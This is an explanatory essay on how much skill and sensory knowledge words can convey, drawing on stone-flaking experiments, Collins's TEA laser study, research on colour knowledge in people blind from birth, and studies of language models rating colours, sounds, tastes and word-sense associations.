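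Peet more usefully suggests that Hannah fails because she does not fully understand what Bill tells her. Understanding comes in degrees. A person who doesn't know what colour lilac is can learn from a friend that a wall is a vibrant lilac, and will know at least that it is brightly coloured. Instructions for cycling refer to sensations of balance and movement that a beginner has not had, so she too understands them only partly. This would also explain why learners often feel that they understand an instruction better after practising.

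Peet goes further and says that if Hannah fully understood Bill, she would know how to ride even if she could not yet do it, like a pianist who has lost her hands but still knows how to play. The comparison is doubtful, because the pianist used to play. Peet also allows that a learner could get the experience she needs from something similar, such as riding a tricycle or walking a tightrope, just as the hearer built up an idea of Vegemite from a stock cube and the smell of dough. A skilled roller-skater will probably understand more of Bill's lesson than someone who has never balanced on anything.

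### What words add to stone flaking

Archaeologists have tested how well people learn to make stone tools with and without speech, mainly to study evolution. The earliest widespread stone tools, called Oldowan, appeared about 2.5 million years ago, and some researchers think the need to teach people to make them favoured the evolution of language. The maker strikes a piece of stone, the core, with another stone to break off thin, sharp flakes.

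People can make a crude stone tool without a teacher. *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* describes 25 participants who had never seen anyone flake stone, 22 of whom made and used a cutting tool. The experiments on teaching therefore mostly measure how much better people do with different kinds of help.

Morgan, Uomini and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental Evidence for the Co-Evolution of Hominin Tool-Making Teaching and Language*, had 184 adults learn stone flaking in chains, with each person passing the skill on to the next. The five conditions were reverse engineering, in which learners had to work out the technique without watching anyone; watching without teaching; basic teaching; teaching with gestures; and teaching with gestures and speech. The researchers measured performance in six ways and report that learners improved with teaching, particularly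 with language, but not from watching and copying alone.

Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius (2018), in *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language*, see less benefit from speech in the same results. They point out that teaching with speech was not significantly better than teaching with gestures alone on any of the six measures. Both descriptions could be accurate, since by their count each condition had only six to eight trials, and a modest benefit from speech could easily have failed to reach statistical significance.

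None of the five conditions limited the teacher to words alone. Cataldo and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that included a group taught by speech without gestures. They recruited 71 students, and one skilled tutor gave each person in the taught groups five minutes of instruction. Participants then had twenty minutes to make as many usable flakes as they could. The quality score in the table is higher for flakes with a longer cutting edge relative to their weight.

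| Instruction | People | Usable flakes per person | Usable share of all flakes | Cutting edge (mm) | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4.3 | 15% | 18.8 | 1.7 |
| Speech only | 23 | 3.3 | 19% | 18.6 | 2.1 |
| Gesture only | 27 | 5.8 | 27% | 24.7 | 3.0 |
| Speech and gesture | 11 | 5.6 | 30% | 28.7 | 3.8 |

The people who heard only speech did significantly worse on all four measures than both groups that saw gestures. They did not differ significantly from people who had received no instruction. Yet they were significantly more satisfied than the uninstructed group on two of three questions about how useful the instruction had been, so they apparently felt they had learned something, even though it did not show in their flakes.

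Five minutes of spoken instruction was clearly a poor substitute for five minutes of gestures, but the experiment does not prove that words are useless for flaking. The uninstructed group had only ten members, so the experiment could not detect a small benefit from words. One tutor gave all the instruction, and he may have been poor at teaching without his hands. He taught before the twenty minutes of flaking began, so the experiment mostly tested advice given in advance rather than corrections given after a bad blow.

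It is harder to say how much words add when the learner can also see what to do. Lombao, Guardiola and Mosquera (2017), in *Teaching to make stone tools*, compared imitation, teaching with gestures and teaching with speech among thirty novices, who all tried to reproduce what an expert was doing. They judged speech the most effective. Cataldo and colleagues describe two experiments on more difficult tools that had different results. In one, Putt and colleagues taught 24 people to make handaxes and found no difference in quality between the axes of those who heard speech and those who did not. In the other, Ohnuma and colleagues taught a later technique, called Levallois, to two groups of ten and also found no difference, although the group that heard speech included senior students who already knew something about stone tools.

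These groups were too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and the studies differ in the tool, the teacher and the way they measured success. Together they suggest that adding speech to a demonstration may help a learner, but probably less than adding a demonstration to speech. That fits the comparison between the knot and the swimming stroke. A beginner who hears "strike near the edge" learns roughly where to aim, but not how to hold the core, how fast to swing or what a good blow feels like. A demonstration shows her some of this.

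### When instructions make people worse

In Putt's experiment, people taught with speech made worse flakes than people taught without it, possibly because they tried too hard to copy the demonstrator. Psychologists who study how people learn movements have found clearer cases of instruction doing harm.

In *Instructions About Physical Principles in Learning a Complex Motor Skill* (1997), Gabriele Wulf and Cornelia Weigelt studied beginners on a ski simulator, a sprung platform on curved rails that a person swings from side to side with her legs. They told some beginners that skilled users push hardest at a particular point in each swing, and let others practise without instructions. The instructed beginners learned less well. The advice correctly described what experts do, so the beginners were right to believe it. But like Polanyi's rule, it described a successful performance without helping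 a beginner produce one, and attending to it seems to have interfered with what the beginners would have discovered for themselves.

Instructions may also cause trouble later. In Richard Masters's *Knowledge, Knerves and Know-how* (1992), some novices read instructions for golf putting before practising. Others practised without instructions while calling out random letters, which made it hard to think up rules of their own. When Masters then put both groups under pressure, the letter-callers kept improving and the instructed players did not. The letter-calling weakens the design, because the groups differed in more than what they had been told. Masters argues that anxious people fall back on rules they can state to control their movements, which disrupts a skill that works better without such control.

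Putting a skill into words can make a person perform it worse. In *Overthinking Skilled Motor Performance* (2008), Kristin Flegal and Michael Anderson asked golfers to spend five minutes describing how they had just been putting. The better golfers who did this then needed about twice as many attempts to get back to their earlier standard as better golfers who had spent the time on an unrelated task. A coach who explains her own stroke may therefore give an inaccurate account and play worse afterwards.

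These studies show that an instruction can be true without being useful. Ordinary testimony is different. If a railway clerk tells a traveller the right time, believing him can hardly make her worse at catching the train. The studies don't support giving up instruction, though, since a beginner who is holding the golf club by the wrong end will gain a lot from being told so.

### A laser that nobody could build from the literature

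Scientific papers are supposed to explain how to repeat the work they report, so laboratories are a good place to look for knowledge that writing fails to convey. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied the spread of a new gas laser, the TEA laser, which works by sending an electrical discharge across gas at ordinary atmospheric pressure. Electricity tends to jump through gas at this pressure in a single arc, but the laser needs an even discharge. In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced that it had solved this problem, and in the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built such a laser or were trying to.

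Nobody Collins spoke to had managed to build the laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone who had worked in one. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from a go-between who had all the particulars but had never built a laser. Lackey's creationist schoolteacher could teach evolution because her pupils needed only what she said. The go-betweens presumably repeated what they had heard just as faithfully, but they could not supply details that nobody had thought to mention.

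One such detail was the length of a wire. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explains that builders working from a circuit diagram naturally put the capacitor, a large and heavy component, on the bench. This made the wire from the capacitor to the laser's upper electrode too long, and because a long wire resists rapid changes of current, the laser would not work. People who had visited a successful laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, as they had seen others do. The diagram correctly showed which parts were connected, but not how far apart they should be.

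Collins states this detail in a couple of sentences, and any reader could learn it once someone had noticed that the length of the wire mattered. The builders who had the knowledge did not know that it was worth telling. Collins reports that most people thought a transformer in another laboratory's laser was insignificant, and that one expert recognised its importance only because of his previous experience. Mistaken beliefs spread just as easily as correct ones. Builders of one design had the impression that they must machine its electrodes very precisely, which one British laboratory could not manage. Another British laboratory shaped them roughly with a file, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that sharing this information would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

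Secrecy also played a part. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article shows that a group has succeeded but never gives enough detail for others to do the same. Another scientist said that he had always told the truth "but not the whole truth". The six smaller British laboratories saw themselves as competitors and shared little. Some attempts to build the laser from papers may therefore have failed because scientists left facts out on purpose, and those failures are not evidence about the limits of language. In 2021 Collins said that the journals had contained very good information on how to build the laser, which is hard to reconcile with what his interviewees told him in the 1970s.

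More detailed writing might have narrowed the gap. A later article gave scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers for one version of the laser. When an American laboratory wanted to build the laser from it, the staff first telephoned the authors to check that the measurements were correct. The call was probably more about trust than skill, but readers cannot put questions to a paper. Even with that much detail, some of what builders needed was hard to put in any document. One British group made what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work and gave up. Owners of big lasers were often no better off, since by one account their machines worked perhaps one day in five.

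Collins concludes that all knowledge, however theoretical, rests partly on tacit rules that may be impossible to state. In his example from algebra, a pupil can say which week he learned to solve equations, but not which week he learned to use a symbol such as *x*, which stands for the same quantity throughout one equation but may stand for a different one in the next. Collins is right that written instructions always assume some skill in the reader, but that doesn't settle whether the skill could be stated. The laser shows how easily people can mistake a fact they haven't noticed for one that nobody could state.

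### Steps, corrections and practice

A teacher of stone flaking can explain many useful things in words. She can describe the order of the steps and tell a beginner to find a place where two surfaces meet at less than a right angle, then strike just behind the edge. She can warn him against hitting the middle of the core, which he might otherwise keep doing for an hour. If he has split firewood, she can tell him how flaking is similar. He could learn all this from a book, and it may help him waste much less flint.

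The learner cannot learn from the book how to adjust his movements to the stone in his hand. He has to find out how hard to swing, how firmly to hold the core, and how to change both as the core gets smaller. He does this by striking and seeing what comes off. The result depends on the blow he has just struck, so no teacher could have known it in advance. A cyclist gets the same kind of feedback from wobbling. Practice without such feedback would not help much, which is why it is so difficult to improve at putting in the dark.

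Spoken instructions become more useful once the learner has made some attempts. "You hit too far from the edge" means little to someone who has never held a hammerstone. After a bad blow, he can learn from it which of the many things he just did was the mistake, and connect it with what he felt. The teacher has to watch him to give this kind of correction, so a book or film can't replace her, though a film could show him the movement. The need for such correction would also explain why the visits in the laser study had such mixed results. Visitors saw somebody else's machine working but made most of their own mistakes after they got home, and Collins found that they often had to phone or go back.

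## What people blind from birth know about colour

A beginner who is told how to flake stone can then try it and find out what the advice left out. Someone blind from birth can't do this with colour, because she can't see it, and touch and hearing give her nothing comparable. Whatever she knows about colour comes from what people say and write, and from her own reasoning. Comparing people blind from birth with sighted people is therefore a good way to find out how much can be learned about a sense from words alone.

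John Locke argued that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. She might learn to say that marigolds are yellow and still think that "yellow" meant their texture. Blind children don't seem to make this mistake. In the 1980s Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind four-year-old called Kelli, who knew that physical objects have colours, that thoughts don't, and that people perceive colours only with their eyes.

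### Arranging colours by similarity

Shepard and Cooper (1992), in *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted*, had people rank all the pairs of nine colour names by how similar the colours are. They then used multidimensional scaling, a statistical method, to turn the rankings into a map with similar colours close together. Sighted people's rankings produced a circle running from red through orange, yellow, green, blue and violet back to red. Colour-blind people with some colour vision produced the same circle when they ranked the names, but when they ranked the colours themselves, red and green ended up close together on the map. So they knew that red and green are very different, although the two looked alike to them. They probably learned this from other people, though Shepard and Cooper think inborn structure may also play a part.

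The people with no sight at all did worse, and all of them fell outside the range of the normally sighted. *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics of Color Names* (Marmor, 1978) describes an early report of this research in which six people blind from birth produced only two clusters, one of warm colours and one of cool. Marmor repeated the task with 48 students, of whom 16 had been totally blind from early infancy, 16 had lost their sight later and 16 could see. This time the early-blind group also produced the colour circle, except that they reversed gold and yellow, and purple and violet.

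The early-blind students differed from one another much more than the sighted students did. Their shared map accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in their rankings, compared with 79 per cent for the sighted. For one blind student the figure was 83 per cent, and for another it was 8. The rankings of students with higher verbal intelligence fitted their group's map better. The students' average verbal IQ was about 114, so blind people in general may know less about colour than Marmor's group did, though several in that group clearly knew a great deal.

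Few of the students had learned about colour in lessons. They mentioned chance conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, and advice on how to dress for sighted people. Marmor points out that language also contains clues. People call a green bluish but never a yellow, and a dictionary she consulted describes yellow as less red than orange. Only five of the early-blind students said they had thought of the rainbow or a colour wheel, and their maps were no better than those of the students who hadn't.

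Blind people also know how colour words behave in sentences. In *Redder reds, redder purples, but not redder blues*, 20 blind and 15 sighted adults rated how natural various comparisons sounded, and both groups found "redder" most natural for comparing two red things. Some blind people even share associations that seem to require sight. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that early-blind people, like sighted people, think of red as heavier than yellow, though less strongly.

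### What animals look like

Knowing how colours are related is different from knowing which things have them. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, gave 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people cards naming 30 animals in Braille or print. The participants sorted the cards into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. For each pair of animals, the researchers counted how many people in each group had put the two together, then correlated the two groups' counts. A correlation of 1 would mean the groups sorted in the same pattern, and 0 would mean their sorting was unrelated.

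They also measured how easily sighted people could put each feature into words, by calculating the chance that two words taken at random from their descriptions of a pile are the same.

| Feature | Chance that sighted people's words match | Blind group with sighted group | Average blind person with sighted group | Average sighted person with sighted group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
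| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

Blind people did worst on animals' colour, which sighted people described briefly and consistently, and best on shape, which sighted people described at length and in varied ways. If blind people had learned about animals mainly by remembering sighted people's descriptions, they should have done best on colour.

Kim and her colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. A blind person who knows that a robin is a bird, and that birds have wings and feathers, can infer that a robin has them without being told. Such inferences will sometimes be wrong in predictable ways. When the researchers asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, 65 per cent of the sighted participants chose the parrot, but 63 per cent of the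 blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Half of the blind participants thought that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. They were also more likely than the sighted to say, correctly, that sharks have scales, which are too fine to see easily.

This method works badly for colour, because polar bears, swans and sheep are all white and have little else in common. Locke had a different explanation for the gap. He thought a blind person could learn a statue's shape from a description, because she has felt shapes, but not its colour. The researchers admit they can't fully rule this out, and some newer work fits Locke's explanation quite well. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, a preregistered study from 2025, found that blind people used gestures less often than sighted people to represent animals and objects that people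 don't handle, but just as often to represent objects that people do handle. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* (Hauptman, Elli and colleagues, 2025) reports that blind and sighted people also disagree more about how similar two birds are than about how similar two places are.

But participants in the sorting task could put the swan and polar bear cards together without knowing how white looks, as long as they knew that people call both animals white. Locke could say that a word is hard to remember without experience of what it names. Or the participants may rarely have heard anyone call these animals white.

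### Facts that nobody mentions

Kim and her colleagues considered whether people talk less about animals' colours than about their shapes, but knew of no evidence that they do. In a published reply, *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*, Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) used a large collection of film and television subtitles to argue that ordinary talk is a poor guide to animals' colours.

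Ordinary talk may be a misleading guide to colour, because speakers leave out what they expect listeners to assume. Someone telling a sighted friend about a swan has no reason to add that it was white, but would mention the colour if it were black. Likewise, people have more reason to call a banana green than yellow. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, report that some smaller language models appear to be misled in this way and name "green" as the colour of a banana. Blind people don't seem to make this mistake.

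Ostarek's objection weakens the case against learning from descriptions. Colour may be easy to describe but come up too rarely for blind people to learn it. In that case, their ignorance of an animal's colour is weak evidence about the limits of language, like the laser builders' ignorance of how long their wire should be, which someone could have told them in a sentence. Blind people do learn some colours from being told. Most of them agree that school buses are yellow, for example, which nobody could work out from knowing what a school bus is for.

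Even when blind people know an object's colour, they may make little use of it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a 2007 study by Andrew Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables, but ignored colour when sorting the same foods into groups. That seems reasonable, since knowing that strawberries and tomatoes are both red doesn't help a blind person shop for them.

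### Explaining colours

People blind from birth often understand colour without knowing particular facts about it, whereas Locke's blind person could repeat facts about colour without understanding it. *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) reports a study of 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people. According to *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021), only half of the blind participants gave yellow as a common colour of bananas, while nearly all the sighted ones did.

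The researchers also asked how likely two objects of the same kind were to have the same colour. Both groups thought this likely for two strawberries and for two stop signs, and less likely for two books or two cars. To check whether participants were just assuming that natural things of one kind are always alike, the researchers also asked how likely two people were to use an object for the same purpose. This time the ratings were low for natural things and high for manufactured ones, so the participants were evidently thinking about colour in particular.

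They could also apply what they knew to things nobody had ever described to them. In one experiment, blind and sighted participants imagined exploring a remote island and finding, for example, a spiky green gem the size of a hand, then judged how likely the next gem of that kind was to be green. The two groups gave very similar answers. *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way as Sighted People*, a press release reproduced by Neuroscience News, calls their judgements identical, which is slightly too strong. With real objects, the blind group distinguished somewhat less than the sighted group between natural things and ordinary manufactured ones, but this difference between the groups disappeared with invented objects.

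Finally, participants explained why things have the colours they do. For objects such as stop signs, about half of each group's explanations appealed to convention, and about a quarter to the need to be visible. The blind participants' reasons could be good even when their facts were wrong. All the sighted participants said polar bears are white, to blend in with the snow. Quite a few blind participants said they are black, to absorb heat and keep warm.

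This is nearly the reverse of Eleanor's position, since she had the verdict on eating meat without the reasons. The blind participants could explain colours in their own words and extend the explanation to new cases, two of the abilities Hills requires for understanding, but some of them lacked the simple fact. They got this understanding from years of conversation and reading in which people mention what colours are for, rather than from bare verdicts, and they worked out a lot for themselves.

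Hauptman, Keil and colleagues tested this kind of reasoning on manufactured objects. They asked 19 people blind from birth and 59 sighted people to estimate how many colours each of 60 objects would have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit candies and painkillers. In each pair, many colours helped only one object serve its purpose. Both groups estimated more colours for the objects that benefited from them. A separate group of sighted people rated how useful many colours were to each object, and these ratings correlated almost equally with the estimates of the blind (0.82) and the sighted (0.84).

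The groups did not agree perfectly. The average correlation with a reference group of 40 sighted people was 0.72 for the other sighted participants and 0.59 for the blind ones. When asked about the fairy-tale book, a sighted person said that the ones at home were colourful, while a blind person said that such books are for children and that colours get their attention. Sighted people can consult their memories, which sometimes include a book that is less colourful than expected.

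The researchers in this study and the animal study tested blind participants at conventions of the US National Federation of the Blind. People who travel to a national convention may be better informed and more used to discussing their blindness than most. Participants in the animal study also averaged more than 15 years of education. The results show what blind people can learn about colour, but are less reliable evidence of what they typically know.

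### Where the brain keeps colour knowledge

When sighted people recall that roses are red, they use areas on the underside of the brain that also respond when they see colours, according to earlier research reviewed in *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex requires a connection with the language system* (2025). Someone blind from birth has never used these areas to see a colour, so her knowledge that roses are red must depend on something else.

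In *Two forms of knowledge representations in the human brain* (2020), Wang, Men and colleagues compared brain activity in blind and sighted people. Some regions supported knowledge of objects' colours only in sighted people, but a region near the front of the left temporal lobe supported it in both groups. They conclude that the brain holds such knowledge in two forms, one derived from the senses and the other from language and reasoning, and that sighted people have both. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, a review of research on how thought depends on the senses, reports that patterns reflecting how similar colours are to one another appeared in the visual cortex in sighted people and in areas associated with language in blind people.

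If Wang and colleagues are right, a sighted person's knowledge that roses are red resembles a blind person's more than Locke supposed. The 2025 study goes further, claiming that even the visual cortex needs a connection with the language system to represent what people know about objects. But brain scans can only show where activity varies with colour, not how much a blind person's knowledge leaves out.

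### Passing as someone who sees colour

The go-betweens in Collins's laser study could talk about a laser they had never built. Collins later became interested in people who can do this much better. While studying physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, he became so immersed in their language that he could more or less pass as one of them, according to Physics World's *Spot the physicist*. He calls this interactional expertise, or fluency in the language of a practice without the ability to carry it out.

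Collins (2004), in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, argues that a community's language depends on its members' bodies, but that an individual can learn the language without having that kind of body. Colour-blind people are an obvious test of this idea. If nobody could see colours, there would be no colour talk to learn, but a colour-blind man who grows up among people who see colours hears such talk all the time.

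Collins, Evans and colleagues tested this in *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006), using an imitation game modelled on Alan Turing's test for machines. A judge with normal colour vision questioned two people without seeing them. One had normal colour vision and answered naturally, while the other was colour-blind and pretended not to be. According to Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008), the judges could not tell which was which. People without perfect pitch, the ability to name a note just by hearing it, also tried to pass as having it, but judges with perfect pitch identified them.

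The people who failed had normal hearing and heard the same notes as the judges. But perfect pitch is rare, so few of them had spent much time listening to people discuss what it is like to have it. The colour-blind participants succeeded despite a sensory deficit, presumably because they had been part of conversations about colour all their lives. The comparison suggests that fluency comes mainly from long exposure to conversation about the experience.

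Passing the test is less impressive for a colour-blind person than for a blind one. Most colour-blind people confuse some colours, such as red and brown, but see others well, and they can use what they see to make sense of what they hear, much as the woman who had never eaten Vegemite could use her memory of a stock cube. The game also allows only questions in words, and Shepard and Cooper's colour-blind participants arranged the colour names normally, having difficulty only when they had to look at the colours. *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise* (2014) finds the idea useful but criticises Collins and Evans for explaining it inconsistently and vaguely. It is certainly unclear how long someone would have to keep up a conversation, or how searching the questions would have to be, before we should call her fluent.

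### Knowing the circle without seeing it

Suppose someone blind from birth knows the colour circle perfectly, can explain why stop signs are red and talks about sunsets as well as anyone. Marmor thinks she would still be missing one part of the meaning of colour names. If she suddenly gained her sight, she could not point to the things the names apply to.

The colour circle alone would not help her do this. If every name moved a third of the way round the circle, the distances between the names would stay the same, so she could know them all without knowing which look belongs to which name. The other things she has learned might help a little. If she knew that yellow is usually lighter than blue, for example, she might correctly guess which of two patches is yellow. But no study here tests whether a blind person knows what seeing yellow is like. By Cath's standards, she has only bronze knowledge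 of it.

Her knowledge would become useful as soon as she could see. She could pick up a banana, recognise it by its shape in her hand, look at it and remember that bananas are yellow. She would then know what yellow looks like, just as Mary could learn which of two painted walls was red by being told. This would work only if she had already learned that bananas are yellow.

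## Language models that judge colours, tones and tastes

People blind from birth learn about colour from words, but they also have their other senses. A language model trained only on text learns only from words, so researchers have used such models to estimate how much writing can convey about how things look, sound and taste. They usually ask models and people the same questions and measure how well the answers agree.

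### Comparing colours by their codes

In an early study, *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, to rate the similarity of pairs of colours, sounds or flavours from 0 to 1. The human raters had seen, heard or tasted these things, but the models received only descriptions. They received colours as hex codes, which specify how much red, green and blue to mix, and flavours as names, such as quinine. The researchers averaged ten ratings per pair from each model and correlated the averages with the human data.

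| Domain | Things compared | What the model received | Highest reported correlation | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones | Frequency in hertz | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 8 tones | Level in decibels | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | 14 colours | Hex code | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 16 speech sounds | Phonetic symbol | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | Name | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | Name | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

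The models also reproduced some well-known patterns. Western listeners hear two notes an octave apart as unusually similar, and the models' ratings rose sharply at that distance. When the researchers turned GPT-3's pitch ratings into a map, the notes formed a spiral with one octave to each turn. GPT-4's colour ratings produced the colour circle.

In the three domains with correlations near 0.9, the models were given numbers that already contained much of the answer. The eight tones in the loudness test ranged from 71.1 to 74.6 decibels, so a program that subtracted one number from the other would probably have done well. Pitch takes a little more knowledge. The distance between two notes in semitones is 12 log₂(*f*₁/*f*₂), where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are their frequencies, so notes of 523.3 and 261.6 hertz are 12 semitones, or one octave, apart. A model also has to know that notes an octave apart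 sound alike, which any introduction to music explains. The word "quinine" contains no such clues, so a model can rate its taste only by drawing on what people have written about it. The lower scores for taste and timbre are therefore probably a better guide to how much writing conveys about the senses.

In the taste experiment, the researchers inferred similarity from how often people mistook one flavour for another, rather than asking them to rate it. Two flavours can be fairly similar without anyone confusing them. GPT-3.5 was asked about similarity itself, so this mismatch may have lowered its taste score.

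### How well people agree

GPT-4's correlation of 0.57 with human ratings of consonants is better than it looks, because the raters agreed only moderately with each other. The noise ceiling is the best score a prediction could reach, given how far human raters agree. For the two domains in which they collected new data, Marjieh and colleagues estimated it by splitting the raters into halves and correlating the halves' averages. The result was 0.90 for pitch and only 0.46 for consonants, and GPT-4 scored slightly above both.

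This suggests that GPT-4's score on consonants was about as good as anyone could expect from these data. It doesn't mean that GPT-4 knows better than people how consonants sound. The average of half the raters is noisier than the average of all of them, so two halves can agree with each other less well than a good prediction agrees with the whole group. The researchers had no similar figures for taste or timbre, so it is hard to say how much of the shortfall there comes from the models.

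The study has other weaknesses. Each prompt contained three worked examples with real human ratings, such as 0.02 for a red and a blue, which the researchers included to make the models answer with numbers. They used the same three for every pair in a domain, so the examples revealed few answers, but they showed the models how people had used the scale. Four of the six datasets were already in print, the colour data since 1954, so the results might have been in the models' training data. That can't fully explain the scores, since the highest was for pitch, where the data were new. Finally, the researchers compared only averages, which don't show how people differ from one another.

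In a further experiment, people and models chose the best of 15 names for each of 330 colours, in English or Russian. Russian has separate everyday words for darker blue (*siniy*) and lighter blue (*goluboy*), and GPT-4 used both when prompted in Russian. On a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance, GPT-4's English answers scored 0.59 against the English speakers' answers. An earlier group of English speakers, tested in a laboratory, scored about 0.75 against the same answers. GPT-4 chose turquoise as its main name for 46 colours, compared with 15 for people.

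### How strongly a word belongs to a sense

Most later studies ask about words. Psychologists have had thousands of people rate how strongly they experience a concept through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell, sensations inside the body, or movement of particular body parts. These ratings describe the concept's sensorimotor features. "Flower" should score high for sight and smell and low for torso movement.

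Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, collected such ratings for about 4,442 words from four models and compared them with existing human ratings. The ratings covered six senses, five parts of the body, and seven features that do not refer directly to the senses or movement, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had also learned from images.

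To allow for disagreement among people, the researchers measured how well one person's ratings of each feature matched another's, and then how well a model's ratings matched a person's. In 16 of 28 comparisons on non-sensorimotor features, they found no evidence that the model matched people less well than people matched each other. The same was true of 4 of 24 comparisons on sensory features and 2 of 20 on movement features.

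The contrast was less clean than the paper's title suggests. GPT-4 had all six successes on sensorimotor features, including four of the six senses, and the other three models had none. The researchers also compared how the models and people arranged the words overall, for example whether pasta came out closer to noodles than to roses. On this test, the two OpenAI models were only about 0.02 worse for the senses than for non-sensorimotor features, but about 0.21 worse for movement. The Google models were more than 0.2 worse for both. So the evidence that text is a poor guide is more consistent for movement than for the senses. Perhaps writers rarely mention which parts of the body an ordinary action uses, just as people rarely mention that a swan is white.

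Another possible reason for low scores is that the questions were about single words, and words such as *toughly* and *wheat* can call different things to mind in different sentences. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, which provides human ratings of ambiguous English words in context, notes that models may struggle particularly with words in isolation.

### Vineyards, nostrils and wheat

The details of such ratings show where models go wrong. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025), four OpenAI models rated 3,611 familiar words for six senses, following the instructions given to the human raters. The table gives the correlations with the human averages for three of the models. To measure agreement between people, the researchers repeatedly split the human raters into two groups of ten and correlated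 the groups' averages. The models were compared with the average of all the raters, so the last column estimates how well two groups of twenty would agree, using the standard formula 2*r*/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the correlation between the groups of ten.

| Sense | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Two groups of ten people | Two groups of twenty (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
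| Hearing | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Touch | −0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Sensations inside the body | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Smell | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Taste | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.64 |

GPT-4 did about as well as a group of ten people on vision, smell and taste, where Lee and colleagues found no significant difference, but the estimates in the last column suggest that it still fell short.

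When GPT-4 and GPT-4o differed widely from the human ratings, they usually rated the word too high. Both rated "vineyard" high for smell and moderate for taste, while people associated it mostly with sight. They also rated "nostril" high for smell and "clothier" high for touch. When later asked about "clothier", one model answered that the profession revolves around materials and clothing. A model's explanation of its own rating is weak evidence about what produced the rating, but this one fits the pattern. The models seem to have attributed to a word the senses associated with related words.

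Other mistakes conflicted with how people use things. The models rated "saline" high for taste because it is salty, but people rated it low, probably because they know it mainly from hospitals. The models rated "wheat" low for taste, but people rated it high, apparently because they were thinking of bread.

Lee and colleagues suggest that some of these ratings may be more accurate than the human ones. A vineyard smells of soil and grapes, and people may have overlooked this because they were picturing rows of vines. This seems right, but the test measures agreement with human ratings, so a model that correctly rated a smell most people forget would score lower.

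### Predicting ratings from word statistics

Studies of chatbots leave some doubt about where the models got their information, because many have learned from images and all may have seen published ratings. Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, avoided both problems by using word embeddings, which are much simpler. An embedding is a list of numbers that a program computes for a word from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Words that occur in similar contexts, such as "breakfast" and "lunch", get similar lists. Their Chinese embeddings came from web pages and news.

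The researchers had collected new ratings of 3,000 Chinese words from 378 people. For each sense and part of the body, they fitted an equation of the form

rating = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ,

where the *x*'s are the numbers in a word's embedding and *b* and the *w*'s are constants chosen to fit the human ratings, with a penalty for large weights. They fitted the equation to nine-tenths of the words and used it to predict the ratings of the rest, repeating this until they had predictions for all 2,859 words with embeddings.

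The predictions had an average correlation of 0.62 with human ratings, ranging from 0.39 for taste to 0.78 for vision. They also roughly reproduced how the words were arranged relative to one another, with a correlation of 0.54 between predicted and human distances. People rated "breakfast" 4.5 out of 5 for taste, and the equation predicted 3.0. They rated "longing" 4.2 for sensations inside the body, and the equation predicted 3.6. So a simple method can recover a good deal of what people report about their senses from which words they use together. The equation still needs human ratings to determine which patterns of word use matter for each sense, because embeddings alone contain no scale for a sense such as taste.

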